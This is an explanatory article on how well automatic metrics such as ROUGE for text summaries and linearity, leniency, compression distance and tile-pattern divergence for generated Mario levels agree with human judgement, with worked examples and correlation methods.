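# How well automatic metrics track human judgement of generated summaries and game levels

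## What ROUGE computes and how it is compared with human judgement

Automatic evaluation scores a program's output with a formula instead of asking people to judge it. Researchers use it wherever programs generate text or game content in bulk, from news summaries to platform-game levels. The formula serves as a proxy metric, a calculated quantity that stands in for the quality people would judge. The usual proxy for summaries is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a generated summary shares with a human-written one. Lin (2004) described the family in *ROUGE* and tested seventeen of its members. ROUGE is still the default, and Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found it in 79% of the recent conference papers on summarisation that they reviewed.

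Researchers use formulas to evaluate text mostly to save money and time. Human judgement remains the accepted standard, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of such metrics, but it is expensive and does not scale. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) tested how well 20 language models fill gaps in stories and articles, using a benchmark of 9,142 items. Their human annotators needed eight minutes on average to judge one answer. At that pace, one person would need about 24,000 hours, or some twelve years of full-time work, to judge one answer per model per item, and the experiment also varied the instructions. Two annotators judged 300 answers each. Five formulas, including ROUGE-1, and a language model prompted to act as a judge scored the rest.

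### Summaries and their references

A summariser takes a document and returns a short text that should keep what matters in it. No document has a single correct summary, so researchers measure how close the program's output is to a summary written by a person, called the reference summary. They reason that a summary more like a person's is better.

References are summaries that people have already written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, with references of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). For news, a common source is the highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail printed with their articles.

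These borrowed reference summaries can be poor. In one of the Reddit posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, a trip to the beach. He mentions that he had a girlfriend for three years but that they never went on dates. His own summary opens with "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a stranger would surely take to mean that the relationship had just ended. ROUGE measures every other summary of the post against his.

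### The formulas

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the generated summary and the reference have in common, so ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 shared pairs of neighbouring words. Three numbers come out of the count:

recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the generated summary

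F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An n-gram that occurs twice in the reference can count at most twice, so a summary gains nothing by repeating "the" more often than the reference does. ROUGE originally measured recall, which is the R in its name, but recall alone rewards length, since a summary that copied the whole article would contain most of the reference's words. Many papers now report F1, which also includes precision and so penalises padding.

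ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams. This is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has L words, recall is L divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is L divided by the number of words in the generated summary.

The four invented summaries below are scored against the reference "the council rejected the new stadium plan", which has seven words and six bigrams.

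| Generated summary | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council approved the new stadium plan | No | 6/7 | 4/6 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| the council rejected the plan | Yes | 5/7 | 3/6 | 5/7 | 0.83 |
| councillors voted down a proposed arena | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the stadium rejected the new council plan | No | 7/7 | 2/6 | 5/7 | 1.00 |

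The first summary reports the opposite of what happened, but it loses credit for only one word in seven because ROUGE gives "rejected" the same weight as "the". It also loses the two bigrams containing "rejected", but still matches "the council", "the new", "new stadium" and "stadium plan". The second summary is true but shorter, and it scores lower than the first in every column. The third is a fair paraphrase, but it shares no words with the reference and so scores zero. The last contains every word in the reference but makes no sense.

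ROUGE cannot detect the first error because it compares the generated summary only with the reference, not with the original document. A false statement lowers the score only through the words that differ from the reference, and a true statement that the reference omits lowers precision just as a false one would.

Two standard adjustments help only to a limited extent. Stemming reduces words to a common root, so "kill" matches "killed", but "councillors" and "council" keep different stems, and "arena" still doesn't match "stadium". Removing very common words takes "the" out of the count, but the false summary still scores 4/5. Lin's 2004 presentation lists the matching of synonyms and paraphrases as ongoing work. Oliva and colleagues consider word-matching metrics especially useful for short outputs, or ones that should follow the reference closely. Word matching is less reliable when there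 are many good ways to say the same thing.

The ROUGE metrics differ in how they treat word order. Lin illustrated this with the reference "police killed the gunman" and three rearrangements. ROUGE-S, in the last column, counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are.

| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
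| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/6 |

The second sentence swaps killer and victim, yet ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 each give it the same score as the first. ROUGE-L scores those two differently, but it ties the second with the third, which ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rank highest. Readers therefore need to know which variant a paper used to interpret its "ROUGE score".

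All of this concerns word order within a sentence. The order of the sentences themselves has little effect on the scores. Shuffling them leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged and can change ROUGE-2 only where the last word of one sentence meets the first word of the next. A common version of ROUGE-L also gives the same score after a shuffle, because it matches each reference sentence separately against the whole summary. A summary that reports the verdict before the crime therefore scores about as well as one that reports them in order.

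The beach post shows the same thing with real output. Stiennon and colleagues print two machine summaries of it. One describes a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago but never mentions that it is his first. The other says it is his first date ever and mentions the cycling and his nerves, though the nerves earn no credit because "nervous" does not match "terrified". By a plain word count, each summary contains 11 of the reference's 21 words, so their ROUGE-1 recall is identical. The second is three words longer, so its F1 is slightly lower (0.45 against 0.48).

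### One reference among many

"Everyone has his/her own good summary", Lin wrote on one of the slides, and asked whether objective evaluation was then possible. Casola and colleagues measured this difficulty by scoring each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L scores across three collections were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100, although human summaries should score well if ROUGE measures quality directly.

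The scores also vary widely within a single document. In SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, the ROUGE-1 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article averaged about 35 points. The outputs of all the summarisation systems together spanned less than 20 points. The two figures use different sets of references, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of system.

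To test whether this changes how systems rank, Casola and colleagues drew references at random, ranked the systems by their scores, and repeated the process a hundred times. With one reference per document, ROUGE rankings on SummEval agreed only weakly to moderately from draw to draw. When they scored each summary by its best match among several references, it took five to ten references per article to make the ROUGE ranking as stable as BERTScore's was with one. BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, so a synonym can count as a match. Averaging scores across references stabilised ROUGE rankings with fewer references than taking the best match did. On a collection of headline-length summaries of at most 75 characters, every metric ranked systems consistently, perhaps because such short texts have little room to differ. Most summarisation datasets have only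 one reference per document.

### Asking people

ROUGE is useful only if its scores track human judgements of summaries. Checking this requires asking people to judge summaries, and how they are asked affects their answers.

Rating scales are the most familiar form of human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark each summary from 1 to 7 on coverage of the post's important information, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. SummEval uses a five-point scale for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Separate marks show where a summary fails, which a single overall mark cannot do, but the marks bunch together. Casola and colleagues had three master's students rate nine summaries of each of 48 documents, four from language models and five from people. The average marks for fluency all fell between 4.68 and 4.82.

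The same students also picked the best and worst of the nine summaries, and these choices showed the differences between models more clearly. They chose Claude 3.5's summary as the worst in 3% of cases and Llama 3's in 20%, though the two models scored almost the same on coherence (4.75 and 4.71) and fluency. Llama 3's lower score for consistency (4.14 against 4.48) probably explains much of the gap.

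In the second form of judgement, a choice, the rater sees two summaries of one document and says which is better. Nobody has to decide what a 5 means, and the results are well suited to training models. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons and trained a summariser on them. A choice doesn't record how much better one summary is, or whether both are excellent or terrible. It also forces raters to weigh one quality against another without guidance, for instance when deciding whether a longer summary that covers more is better than a crisp one.

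Juries are more common for games, where a judge has to explore the result before assessing it. The best-documented case is an annual contest for programs that build settlements in the block-building game Minecraft. Under the rules in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), each program builds on three maps its makers have not seen, and judges award 0 to 10 points for adaptability, functionality, narrative and aesthetics. The judges include architects, game designers, people who make Minecraft modifications, and volunteers, according to *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021). The organisers deliberately left out a computed measure of quality, hoping they might one day learn from the human scores what such a measure would need.

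They also considered asking for preferences but decided against it. *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), the report on the first year, explains that they wanted scores on several dimensions, with enough steps to cover work below, at and above human level. The winner that year averaged 4.38 from eight judges. This score can be interpreted on its own because the scale has fixed points. *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) gives 5 as the level of a "naive human" and 10 as "superhuman", and treats scores from different years as comparable. This is a little optimistic, since the panel includes guests and its idea of a naive human may change.

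A jury's published result is usually less detailed than a full set of ratings. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) uses five human scores per program, one for each of the four categories and one overall, each averaged over all the judges. These averages can show whether a metric ranks the programs as the jury did, but not whether it would identify the better of two settlements by the same program.

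### Agreement and correlation

When people choose between two outputs, the natural measure is the agreement rate, which is how often the metric scores the person's chosen output higher. Random guessing would produce an agreement rate of 50%.

With ratings, researchers use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's coefficient asks how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's discards the scores and keeps only the ranks. If d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs, then without ties

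Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient goes through all possible pairs of outputs and counts those that the metric and the people put in the same order:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric swaps the top two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and the agreement rate is 5/6, or 83%. Without ties, τ is twice the agreement rate minus one, so a τ of 0.3 corresponds to 65% agreement. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) prefers Kendall's τ because it is based on pairs, and researchers mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better.

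People disagree with each other, so a metric should not be expected to agree with them perfectly on any measure. It should be compared with the human ceiling, which is the agreement between two people who judge the same outputs. On a subset of the comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), and their hired raters agreed with them 77% of the time (±2 points). A metric that matched individual raters on 70% of such pairs would agree with them about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

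"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the rate at which two people agree, because a metric can exceed it simply by being less erratic than a single rater. Suppose that on every pair, each person independently has an 84% chance of picking the majority's favourite. Two people would then agree on 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), but a metric that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with any one of them 84% of the time.

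The comparison also has to use the same measure on both sides. Hossain and colleagues report the agreement between their two annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and averages 0.654. They report each annotator's agreement with the language-model judge as Spearman correlations, which average 0.601 and 0.564, and they describe the gap as small. It may be, but kappa and Spearman's ρ are different scales. On narrative consistency, one of the five qualities, the judge's correlations with both annotators (0.648 and 0.571) are higher than the annotators' kappa with each other (0.490). Without the Spearman correlation between the two annotators, readers cannot tell how close the judge came to the level of agreement between them.

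### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

Which scores are correlated matters more than which correlation coefficient is used. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe the two standard options. In both, several systems summarise the same documents, and every summary gets a metric score and a human score.

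The system-level correlation measures how well a metric orders systems. To compute it, one averages each system's metric scores and human scores over all documents, then correlates the two sets of averages. With 16 systems there are 16 data points, regardless of the number of documents.

To compute the item-level correlation, researchers take each document in turn and correlate the metric's scores with the human scores across the different systems' summaries of it, then average these correlations over all documents. This measures how well the metric orders individual outputs.

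The two can disagree completely. In the invented example below, three systems summarise four documents. Each cell shows the human rating out of 7, then the metric's score out of 100.

| Document | System A | System B | System C | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 28 | 5 / 36 | 3 / 30 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 5 / 40 | 6 / 30 | 4 / 31 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 7 / 45 | 4 / 38 | 5 / 25 | 2 of 3 |
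| 4 | 6 / 39 | 5 / 32 | 4 / 34 | 2 of 3 |
| Average | 6 / 38 | 5 / 34 | 4 / 30 | 3 of 3 |

The metric's average scores rank A above B above C, as people do. The three systems are also evenly spaced in both the metric's and the human averages, so all three system-level coefficients equal 1. On single documents, the metric orders only 6 of the 12 pairs correctly, which gives an agreement rate of 50% and an average τ of zero, no better than chance. Its errors fall in different directions on different documents, so they cancel out in the averages.

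A buyer could rely on this metric to choose between summarisers, but it would not be reliable for choosing between two summaries of the same article, or in any program that keeps only its highest-scoring output.

Papers use different names for these measures. Deutsch and colleagues call the second one "summary-level". *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) calls it "input-level" and uses "item-level" for a correlation across documents within one system. Another option is to pool all the summaries and compute one coefficient, but this mixes in differences between documents. A metric can then look good because some articles are easy to summarise and their summaries score highly with both the metric and human judges. The 2024 paper combines four ways of grouping the scores with three coefficients to get twelve measures, and reports that any two of them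 rank metrics differently, especially when the grouping differs. A reported correlation of 0.6 with human judgement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the grouping and the coefficient.

Chance is the other reason for caution, because a correlation over a few dozen systems could easily have come out differently with other systems. Deutsch and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw systems and documents at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recompute the correlation each time to see how much it varies. In simulations on three datasets, 95% intervals made this way contained the system-level correlation for held-out systems and documents 82%, 98% and 94% of the time. When they resampled only the documents, the intervals contained it just 58%, 70% and 68% of the time. The correlation therefore depends a good deal on which systems a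 study includes, and a metric that ranked last year's systems well may not do the same for this year's.

The original evidence for ROUGE is at the system level. Lin averaged each system's ROUGE scores and correlated these averages with the average marks that human assessors had given the same systems for coverage, meaning how much of the reference's content their summaries contained. These results help assess how well ROUGE ranks systems by coverage, but they do not establish how well it tracks accuracy or readability, or whether it can distinguish a good summary of an article from a bad one.

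## What solvability and pattern metrics for game levels measure

ROUGE needs a reference summary, but a generated game level usually has no human-made version to compare it with. Researchers therefore measure the level itself, either by having a program try to finish it or by computing a score from the arrangement of its parts.

Procedural content generation (PCG) uses algorithms to create game content. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025) gives two early examples: Rogue (1980), which used it to provide endless level layouts, and Elite (1984), which used it to fit large star systems on limited hardware. Generators now also produce rules, dialogue and 3D models, but much of the research focuses on levels. A popular test case is Infinite Mario Bros., a clone of the platform game Super Mario Bros. in which the player runs and jumps from left to right. In *An Empirical Evaluation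 of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015) call it simple enough for quick experiments and still entertaining.

Researchers have never agreed on how to evaluate level generators. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (2024) describes this as unsurprising because a level must meet several aesthetic and functional requirements at once, and people can disagree about whether it does.

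### A level as a grid of tiles

A Mario level is a two-dimensional grid of tiles. Each tile is either empty or holds one thing, such as solid ground, a brick, a coin, an enemy or part of a pipe. *Understanding Mario* (Summerville, Mariño and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes 13 types of tile. The experiment by Mariño and colleagues used levels 160 tiles wide and 15 high.

A program can store a level as text because every tile has a type. In the two invented levels below, X is solid ground, S is brick, a hyphen is empty space, and E is an enemy that turns back at edges. Mario starts on the left.

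Level A:

```
----------------------------
-----SSSSSSSSS--------------
-----XE-E-E-EX--------------
XXXXXXXXXXXXXXXX--XXXX--XXXX
```

Level B:

```
----------------------------
----------------------------
------------------EE----EE--
XXXXXXXXXXXXXXXX--XXXX--XXXX
```

Two Mario levels, A and B, each have four enemies and two gaps of width 2. In level A, the enemies are shut in a chamber, and Mario can run across its roof without meeting any of them. In level B, they stand where Mario lands after jumping each gap. Almost anyone would find level B harder.

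### Testing whether a level can be finished

The most basic requirement is solvability, which many papers call playability. The usual test is a search algorithm called A* ("A star"), which looks for the cheapest route from a start to a goal. In a Mario level it works roughly like this:

1. The program records the starting state, which includes Mario's position and speed and the positions of the enemies.
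2. It simulates each move Mario could make from there, such as running or jumping, and stores the resulting states. It discards any in which Mario dies.
3. For each stored state, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the cost still to come.
4. It picks the state with the lowest total, simulates the moves from that one, and carries on until Mario crosses the finish line or the program runs out of states or time.

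A Mario level is solvable if Mario can reach the end. Summerville and colleagues search for a path through the grid, giving each jump a weight of 2 and any other action a weight of 1, so that the path includes jumps only where Mario needs them. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020) run the A* agent that won a 2009 Mario competition and record how far across the scene it gets. That gives a score instead of a yes or no, but the score can mislead, because a scene with an impassable wall nine tenths of the way along gets 0.9 even though nobody can finish it.

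A solvability test shows whether a particular agent can finish a level. In *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022) tried an A* agent by Robin Baumgarten on some of the original Super Mario Bros. levels. It failed on several, although people have been finishing these levels since 1985. The agent's heuristic is the estimated time needed to reach the right-hand edge of the screen, so it usually heads right, but some levels have barriers that Mario can only pass by going back.

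The opposite error, passing a level that most people can't finish, is probably more serious for players. The agent plans inside a simulation of the game, so it has no reaction time and can start a jump on exactly the right frame (one update of the screen). It can finish a level that requires ten frame-perfect jumps in a row, which most people can't do. A more thorough search would eliminate the false failures but make these false passes more common, because it would find any solution, however contorted. The Mario competitions had separate tracks for playing well and for playing like a person, as Togelius, Shaker and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*.

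Both of the levels above pass the solvability check, and so would a level of only flat ground. The check is useful for rejecting unsolvable levels but much less useful for deciding which levels to keep.

Some generators need no solvability test because they build only levels that Mario can finish. *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) describes Launchpad, which lays out platforms according to a model of how far the player can move. The generator in *Evolving Levels for Super Mario Bros Using Grammatical Evolution* (Shaker, Nicolau and colleagues, 2012) restricts the heights at which it places objects so that Mario can always reach them. This restriction also kept it from stacking hills high.

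### Linearity, leniency and density

The best-known pattern metrics are linearity and leniency, both of which Smith and Whitehead introduced. Linearity describes how closely the heights of the platforms follow a straight line. The program takes the centre point of each platform, fits a line through the points by linear regression, and averages the vertical distances between the points and the line:

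average distance = sum of |platform height − height of the line there| ÷ number of platforms

Four evenly spaced platforms at heights 2, 4, 6 and 8 lie exactly on a line, so their average distance from it is 0. Platforms at heights 2, 4, 2 and 4 give an average of 0.8. The steady climb is therefore more linear than the row of small bumps, and exactly as linear as a flat floor. The formula measures straightness, though people may take the name to mean flatness.

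Leniency is meant to approximate how forgiving a level is. Smith and Whitehead gave each kind of obstacle a weight. Later papers mostly use the weights that Shaker and colleagues chose for Infinite Mario Bros.:

leniency = power-ups − 0.5 × (cannons + flower tubes + gaps) − enemies − average gap width

Power-ups are mushrooms and flowers that make Mario bigger or let him throw fire. Flower tubes are pipes with a dangerous plant inside.

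Levels A and B both have a leniency score of −7. Each has two gaps (−1), four enemies (−4) and an average gap width of 2 (−2), and neither has power-ups, cannons or flower tubes. The levels differ only in where the objects are, which leniency doesn't measure because it counts objects. Mariño and colleagues make the same point about a level full of enemies with an easy path through it.

The formula can also rate a level as more lenient after a designer adds a hazard. A level with one gap four tiles wide scores −0.5 − 4 = −4.5. Adding a second gap one tile wide lowers the average width to 2.5 and raises the score to −1 − 2.5 = −3.5. Power-ups can cancel out enemies, so a level with ten of each scores 0, the same as an empty floor. Shaker and colleagues print a level that got the highest leniency score of all despite having four enemies, because 85% of its boxes hid power-ups, which help only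 players who hit the boxes.

Smith and Whitehead wrote that they "hesitate to quantify the difficulty" of a level because difficulty is subjective and depends on the order of the obstacles. They based their weights on an intuitive sense of what is forgiving.

Density is the average number of hills or platforms stacked at each horizontal position. Ten columns with one hill each have the same density as two columns with five hills and eight with none, even though the hills are spread out in the first case and stacked in the second. Shaker and colleagues show two dense levels, one with scattered hills and one with stacked hills, and suggest reading density together with linearity, which was 0.4 for the scattered level and 0.9 for the stacked one. The linearity scores differ because their version of the metric uses only the highest platform or hill at each position.

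Comparing these scores across papers requires checking their scale and direction. Researchers usually rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 over the levels in their own study, so a density of 1 means only that no other level in that study was denser. Mariño and colleagues warn that their values are not comparable with those from other papers for this reason. The direction of the scores also varies. Smith and Whitehead gave highly linear levels a linearity of 0 and harsh levels a high leniency score. Shaker and colleagues reversed both scales. Summerville and colleagues kept the reversed linearity scale but returned to the original direction for leniency, so a higher "leniency" means a more challenging level. They also divide leniency by the width of the level so that long levels don't accumulate penalties just because of their length.

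Summerville and colleagues add 85 metrics of their own, most of them very simple. For each type of tile they record how common it is, whether it appears at all, and the mean and spread of its horizontal and vertical positions. A few of the others need more explanation:

- Enemy sparsity is the average horizontal distance between the enemies and their mean position. It is 2 for level A and 3 for level B.
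- Jump count is the number of jumps on the path that the A* search finds.
- Path length percentage is the number of tiles on that path divided by all the tiles in the level. For a flat level of 160 by 15 tiles it is about 7%.
- Symmetry compares the sizes and positions of the objects in the four quarters of the level, with 0 for a perfect match. Since it compares top with bottom as well as left with right, a level with ground below and open sky above can't reach 0.

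They also use negative space, an earlier metric, which is the share of the empty space that the player can reach.

Enemy sparsity separates the two invented levels, but only because the enemies in level B are further apart. It doesn't measure gaps, so moving all four enemies in level B well away from the landings, while keeping the same distances between them, would leave it at 3. Jump count ranks the two levels in the wrong order. Mario needs three jumps in level A, including one onto the harmless roof, but only two in level B.

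### Comparing one level with another

Linearity, leniency and density describe levels one at a time. To find out whether a generator keeps producing the same level, researchers need a distance between levels, and a common choice is compression distance. Shaker and colleagues first turn each level into a sequence of symbols by moving from left to right and noting where the ground rises or falls, where a gap begins or ends, and where there are enemies or items. A standard file-compression program then shrinks each sequence separately and the two joined together. If C stands for the compressed length,

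compression distance = (C(both joined) − the smaller of the two C values) ÷ the larger of the two C values

Suppose two levels compress to 100 and 120 characters. If the joined sequence compresses to 130, the program has reused much of one level to encode the other, and the distance is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25. If the joined sequence compresses to 210, the levels have little in common, and the distance is (210 − 100)/120 = 0.92.

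Compression distance is easy to compute but can be hard to interpret. Shaker and colleagues compared three generators and found distances above 0.6 for 93%, 91% and 89% of the pairs of levels, so the metric barely distinguished the generators. Beukman and colleagues tested the metric on sets of 100 levels, comparing all 4,950 pairs in each set. Distances rose with level size until nearly all pairs of large levels looked about equally different, regardless of their content. The distances also changed markedly when the researchers encoded the same Mario levels differently, for instance tile by tile instead of column by column. Comparing compression distances from two papers is therefore risky unless both used levels of the same size and the same encoding.

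Tile-pattern divergence is the level metric that most resembles ROUGE, because it compares a generated level with a human-made one. In *Tile Pattern KL-Divergence for Analysing and Evolving Game Levels*, Lucas and Volz (2019) slide a small window over the level, one tile at a time, and count how often each pattern of tiles appears. These patterns are something like two-dimensional n-grams. A 2 × 2 window fits into a level of 160 × 15 tiles in 159 × 14 = 2,226 positions. The first level of Super Mario Bros. (1-1) contains 90 different patterns of that size, and the most common, plain sky, occurs 2,100 times. With a 4 × 4 window there are 570 patterns, and half of them occur only once or twice.

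Dividing the counts by their total turns them into frequencies. If P(x) is the frequency of pattern x in the model level and Q(x) its frequency in the generated one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = sum over all patterns of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

As an example, suppose there are only two patterns, sky and brick. Each makes up half of the model level, while the generated level is 90% sky and 10% brick. The frequencies are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and

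D(P‖Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The metric is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical frequencies give 0, and larger values mean less similar levels. Lucas and Volz add a tiny constant to the frequencies because a pattern missing from the generated level would otherwise cause a division by zero.

Starting the comparison from the generated level instead gives D(Q‖P) = 0.37, compared with D(P‖Q) = 0.51. D(P‖Q) is large when the generated level lacks patterns that the model has, so it resembles recall in ROUGE. D(Q‖P) is large when the generated level contains patterns that the model lacks, which makes it more like precision. Lucas and Volz usually weight the two equally, which gives a combined divergence of 0.44 here. When they guided a generator with D(Q‖P) alone, it produced dull levels made mostly of sky, because sky is always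 a safe pattern.

An exact copy of level 1-1 scores a perfect 0. The purpose of the generator, though, is to produce something new that looks and plays like the original, so the best possible score goes to a level with nothing new in it. (A copied reference summary gets full marks from ROUGE in the same way, but there the copy would at least be a usable summary.)

Other levels can score 0 too. Suppose each section of a level begins and ends with a few columns of flat ground and sky. Swapping two sections then leaves every pattern count the same, so a level that puts its hardest section first matches the model as well as one that builds up to it. ROUGE has the same weakness with shuffled sentences. Lucas and Volz acknowledge that their method doesn't directly capture how a level progresses through different phases.

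They also point out that the count treats two patterns as entirely different even if they differ in one irrelevant tile, much as ROUGE treats "arena" and "stadium" as unrelated words. A section cut from the human-made level 1-1 often scores worse on similarity to that level than a generated level of the same width, because the original spreads its patterns over a long level while the generator packs as many as possible into a short one.

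To check that the metric measures something real, Lucas and Volz computed the divergences between the original Super Mario Bros. levels in a public collection and grouped the levels by similarity. The levels formed three clusters, which matched the overworld, underground and athletic levels (athletic levels have widely spaced platforms). This is decent evidence that the divergence reflects a level's style. It isn't evidence about quality, because the professionally designed levels fell into all three clusters, and Lucas and Volz left tests with players to future work.

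### Scoring levels by how an agent plays them

Beukman and colleagues wanted metrics that would work for any game without hand-assigned weights for enemies and gaps. They computed both metrics from an A* agent's attempt at the level.

A* diversity compares two levels by the actions that solve them. The agent's solution to each level becomes a string with one symbol per action. The diversity is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. If one solution is five steps right and the other is two steps right, a jump and two more steps right, one substitution is enough and the diversity is 1/5 = 0.2.

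Beukman and colleagues showed this advantage with mazes of 30 by 30 tiles that all had the same path from start to finish, with the unreachable remainder filled at random. Compression distance rated most pairs as highly diverse, while A* diversity gave every pair 0, which is right if diversity means diversity of play. A score of 0 is less convincing when levels play the same but look different. Two Mario levels with the same jumps, one in a bare landscape and one full of hills and coins, could score 0, though few players would call them identical. A* diversity is also undefined for a level that the agent can't finish, and it covers only the route that the agent takes.

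A* difficulty measures how much of the search was wasted:

A* difficulty = states explored off the best path ÷ all reachable states

A level with many dead ends should force the agent to explore more before it finds the way. This is a plausible sign of difficulty in a maze, since people get lost in dead ends too. It fits Mario less well, because much of the difficulty there is in the timing. If the agent finds a frame-perfect jump at once, that jump adds almost nothing to the score.

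The experiments support this, though the most important ones are small. Beukman and colleagues took 20 mazes from each of five difficulty settings of an online maze generator. A* difficulty separated "very easy" and "easy" mazes from the rest but gave similar scores to "moderate", "difficult" and "very difficult" ones. The settings are the generator's labels, and no one timed people solving the mazes. On ten original Mario levels, neither A* difficulty nor leniency rose or fell significantly from earlier to later levels. Ten levels are enough to detect only a strong trend, and later levels may not be harder.

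The two difficulty measures also barely agree with each other. Across about 4,000 mazes, the correlation between leniency and A* difficulty was −0.17. It has the expected sign and, with so many mazes, is very unlikely to be chance, but each measure accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Across about 2,500 Mario levels, there was no significant correlation. At least one of them must be a poor measure of difficulty in Mario, but the comparison can't show which.

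Mazes have no enemies or gaps, so Beukman and colleagues defined a maze's leniency as the fraction of paths that lead to dead ends. Taken literally, this makes a maze with more dead ends more lenient, which is backwards. The researchers were surprised that leniency rose with the difficulty setting, but their definition may be enough to explain it.

### From describing generators to judging levels

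Smith and Whitehead proposed linearity and leniency to describe a generator's expressive range, not to grade individual levels. Expressive range means the variety of levels a generator produces and its bias towards certain kinds. They generate a large number of levels, 10,000 in most of their charts, compute both metrics for each, and plot the results as a heatmap with linearity on one axis and leniency on the other. Bright areas are the kinds of level the generator makes often, and empty areas are kinds it rarely or never makes.

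The heatmap showed that Launchpad strongly favoured linear levels, which Smith and Whitehead had not intended. They traced the bias to a small late change in the program. To give levels some visible repetition, they had slightly raised the chance that an obstacle would reappear soon after its first use, and repeated upward jumps form a straight slope. They write that they would never have noticed the effect without the heatmap. Leniency is a crude guide to difficulty, but a crude measure can still reveal that a generator's output has shifted.

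Neither a level's position on an expressive range chart nor the share of the chart a generator covers shows whether the levels are good. The results also depend on which metrics are used as axes, so *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (2023) says the method is informative provided that people choose the metrics carefully. The textbook chapter *Evaluating content generators*, by Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, advises using metrics as far removed as possible from the generator's own settings. If a designer sets the difficulty and then measures difficulty, the chart can only confirm that the setting works. The chapter treats questions about players' experience separately and recommends asking players.

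Researchers gradually went from using the metrics for description to using them for evaluation, which Smith and Whitehead had not ruled out. They argued that a generator's worth lies in the style and range of its levels and described linearity as an aesthetic measure, but added that the two metrics were "not sufficient on their own". In 2012, Shaker and colleagues used the metrics to compare three generators and warned that a wider range doesn't necessarily mean better levels.

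Two years later, Horn, Dahlskog and colleagues (2014) turned the metrics into a benchmark in *A Comparative Evaluation of Procedural Level Generators in the Mario AI Framework*. They applied six of the metrics to seven generators and to the original Super Mario Bros. levels, and released the code so that others could test new generators in the same way. They still called them "expressivity metrics", but researchers use benchmarks to show that a new system is an improvement. When the results table includes the original game, it is tempting to treat scores close to the original's as success.

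Canossa and Smith (2015), in *Towards a Procedural Evaluation Technique*, developed their metrics in discussions with design students. Summerville and colleagues report that they grouped the metrics into aesthetics, difficulty, topology (the shape of the space) and strategy. People judge levels by these qualities, but not by linearity or density. The difficulty metrics sort a level's challenges by source instead of adding them into one total. According to Mariño and colleagues, some of the definitions are too informal to program, so not all of the metrics can be used as automatic scores.

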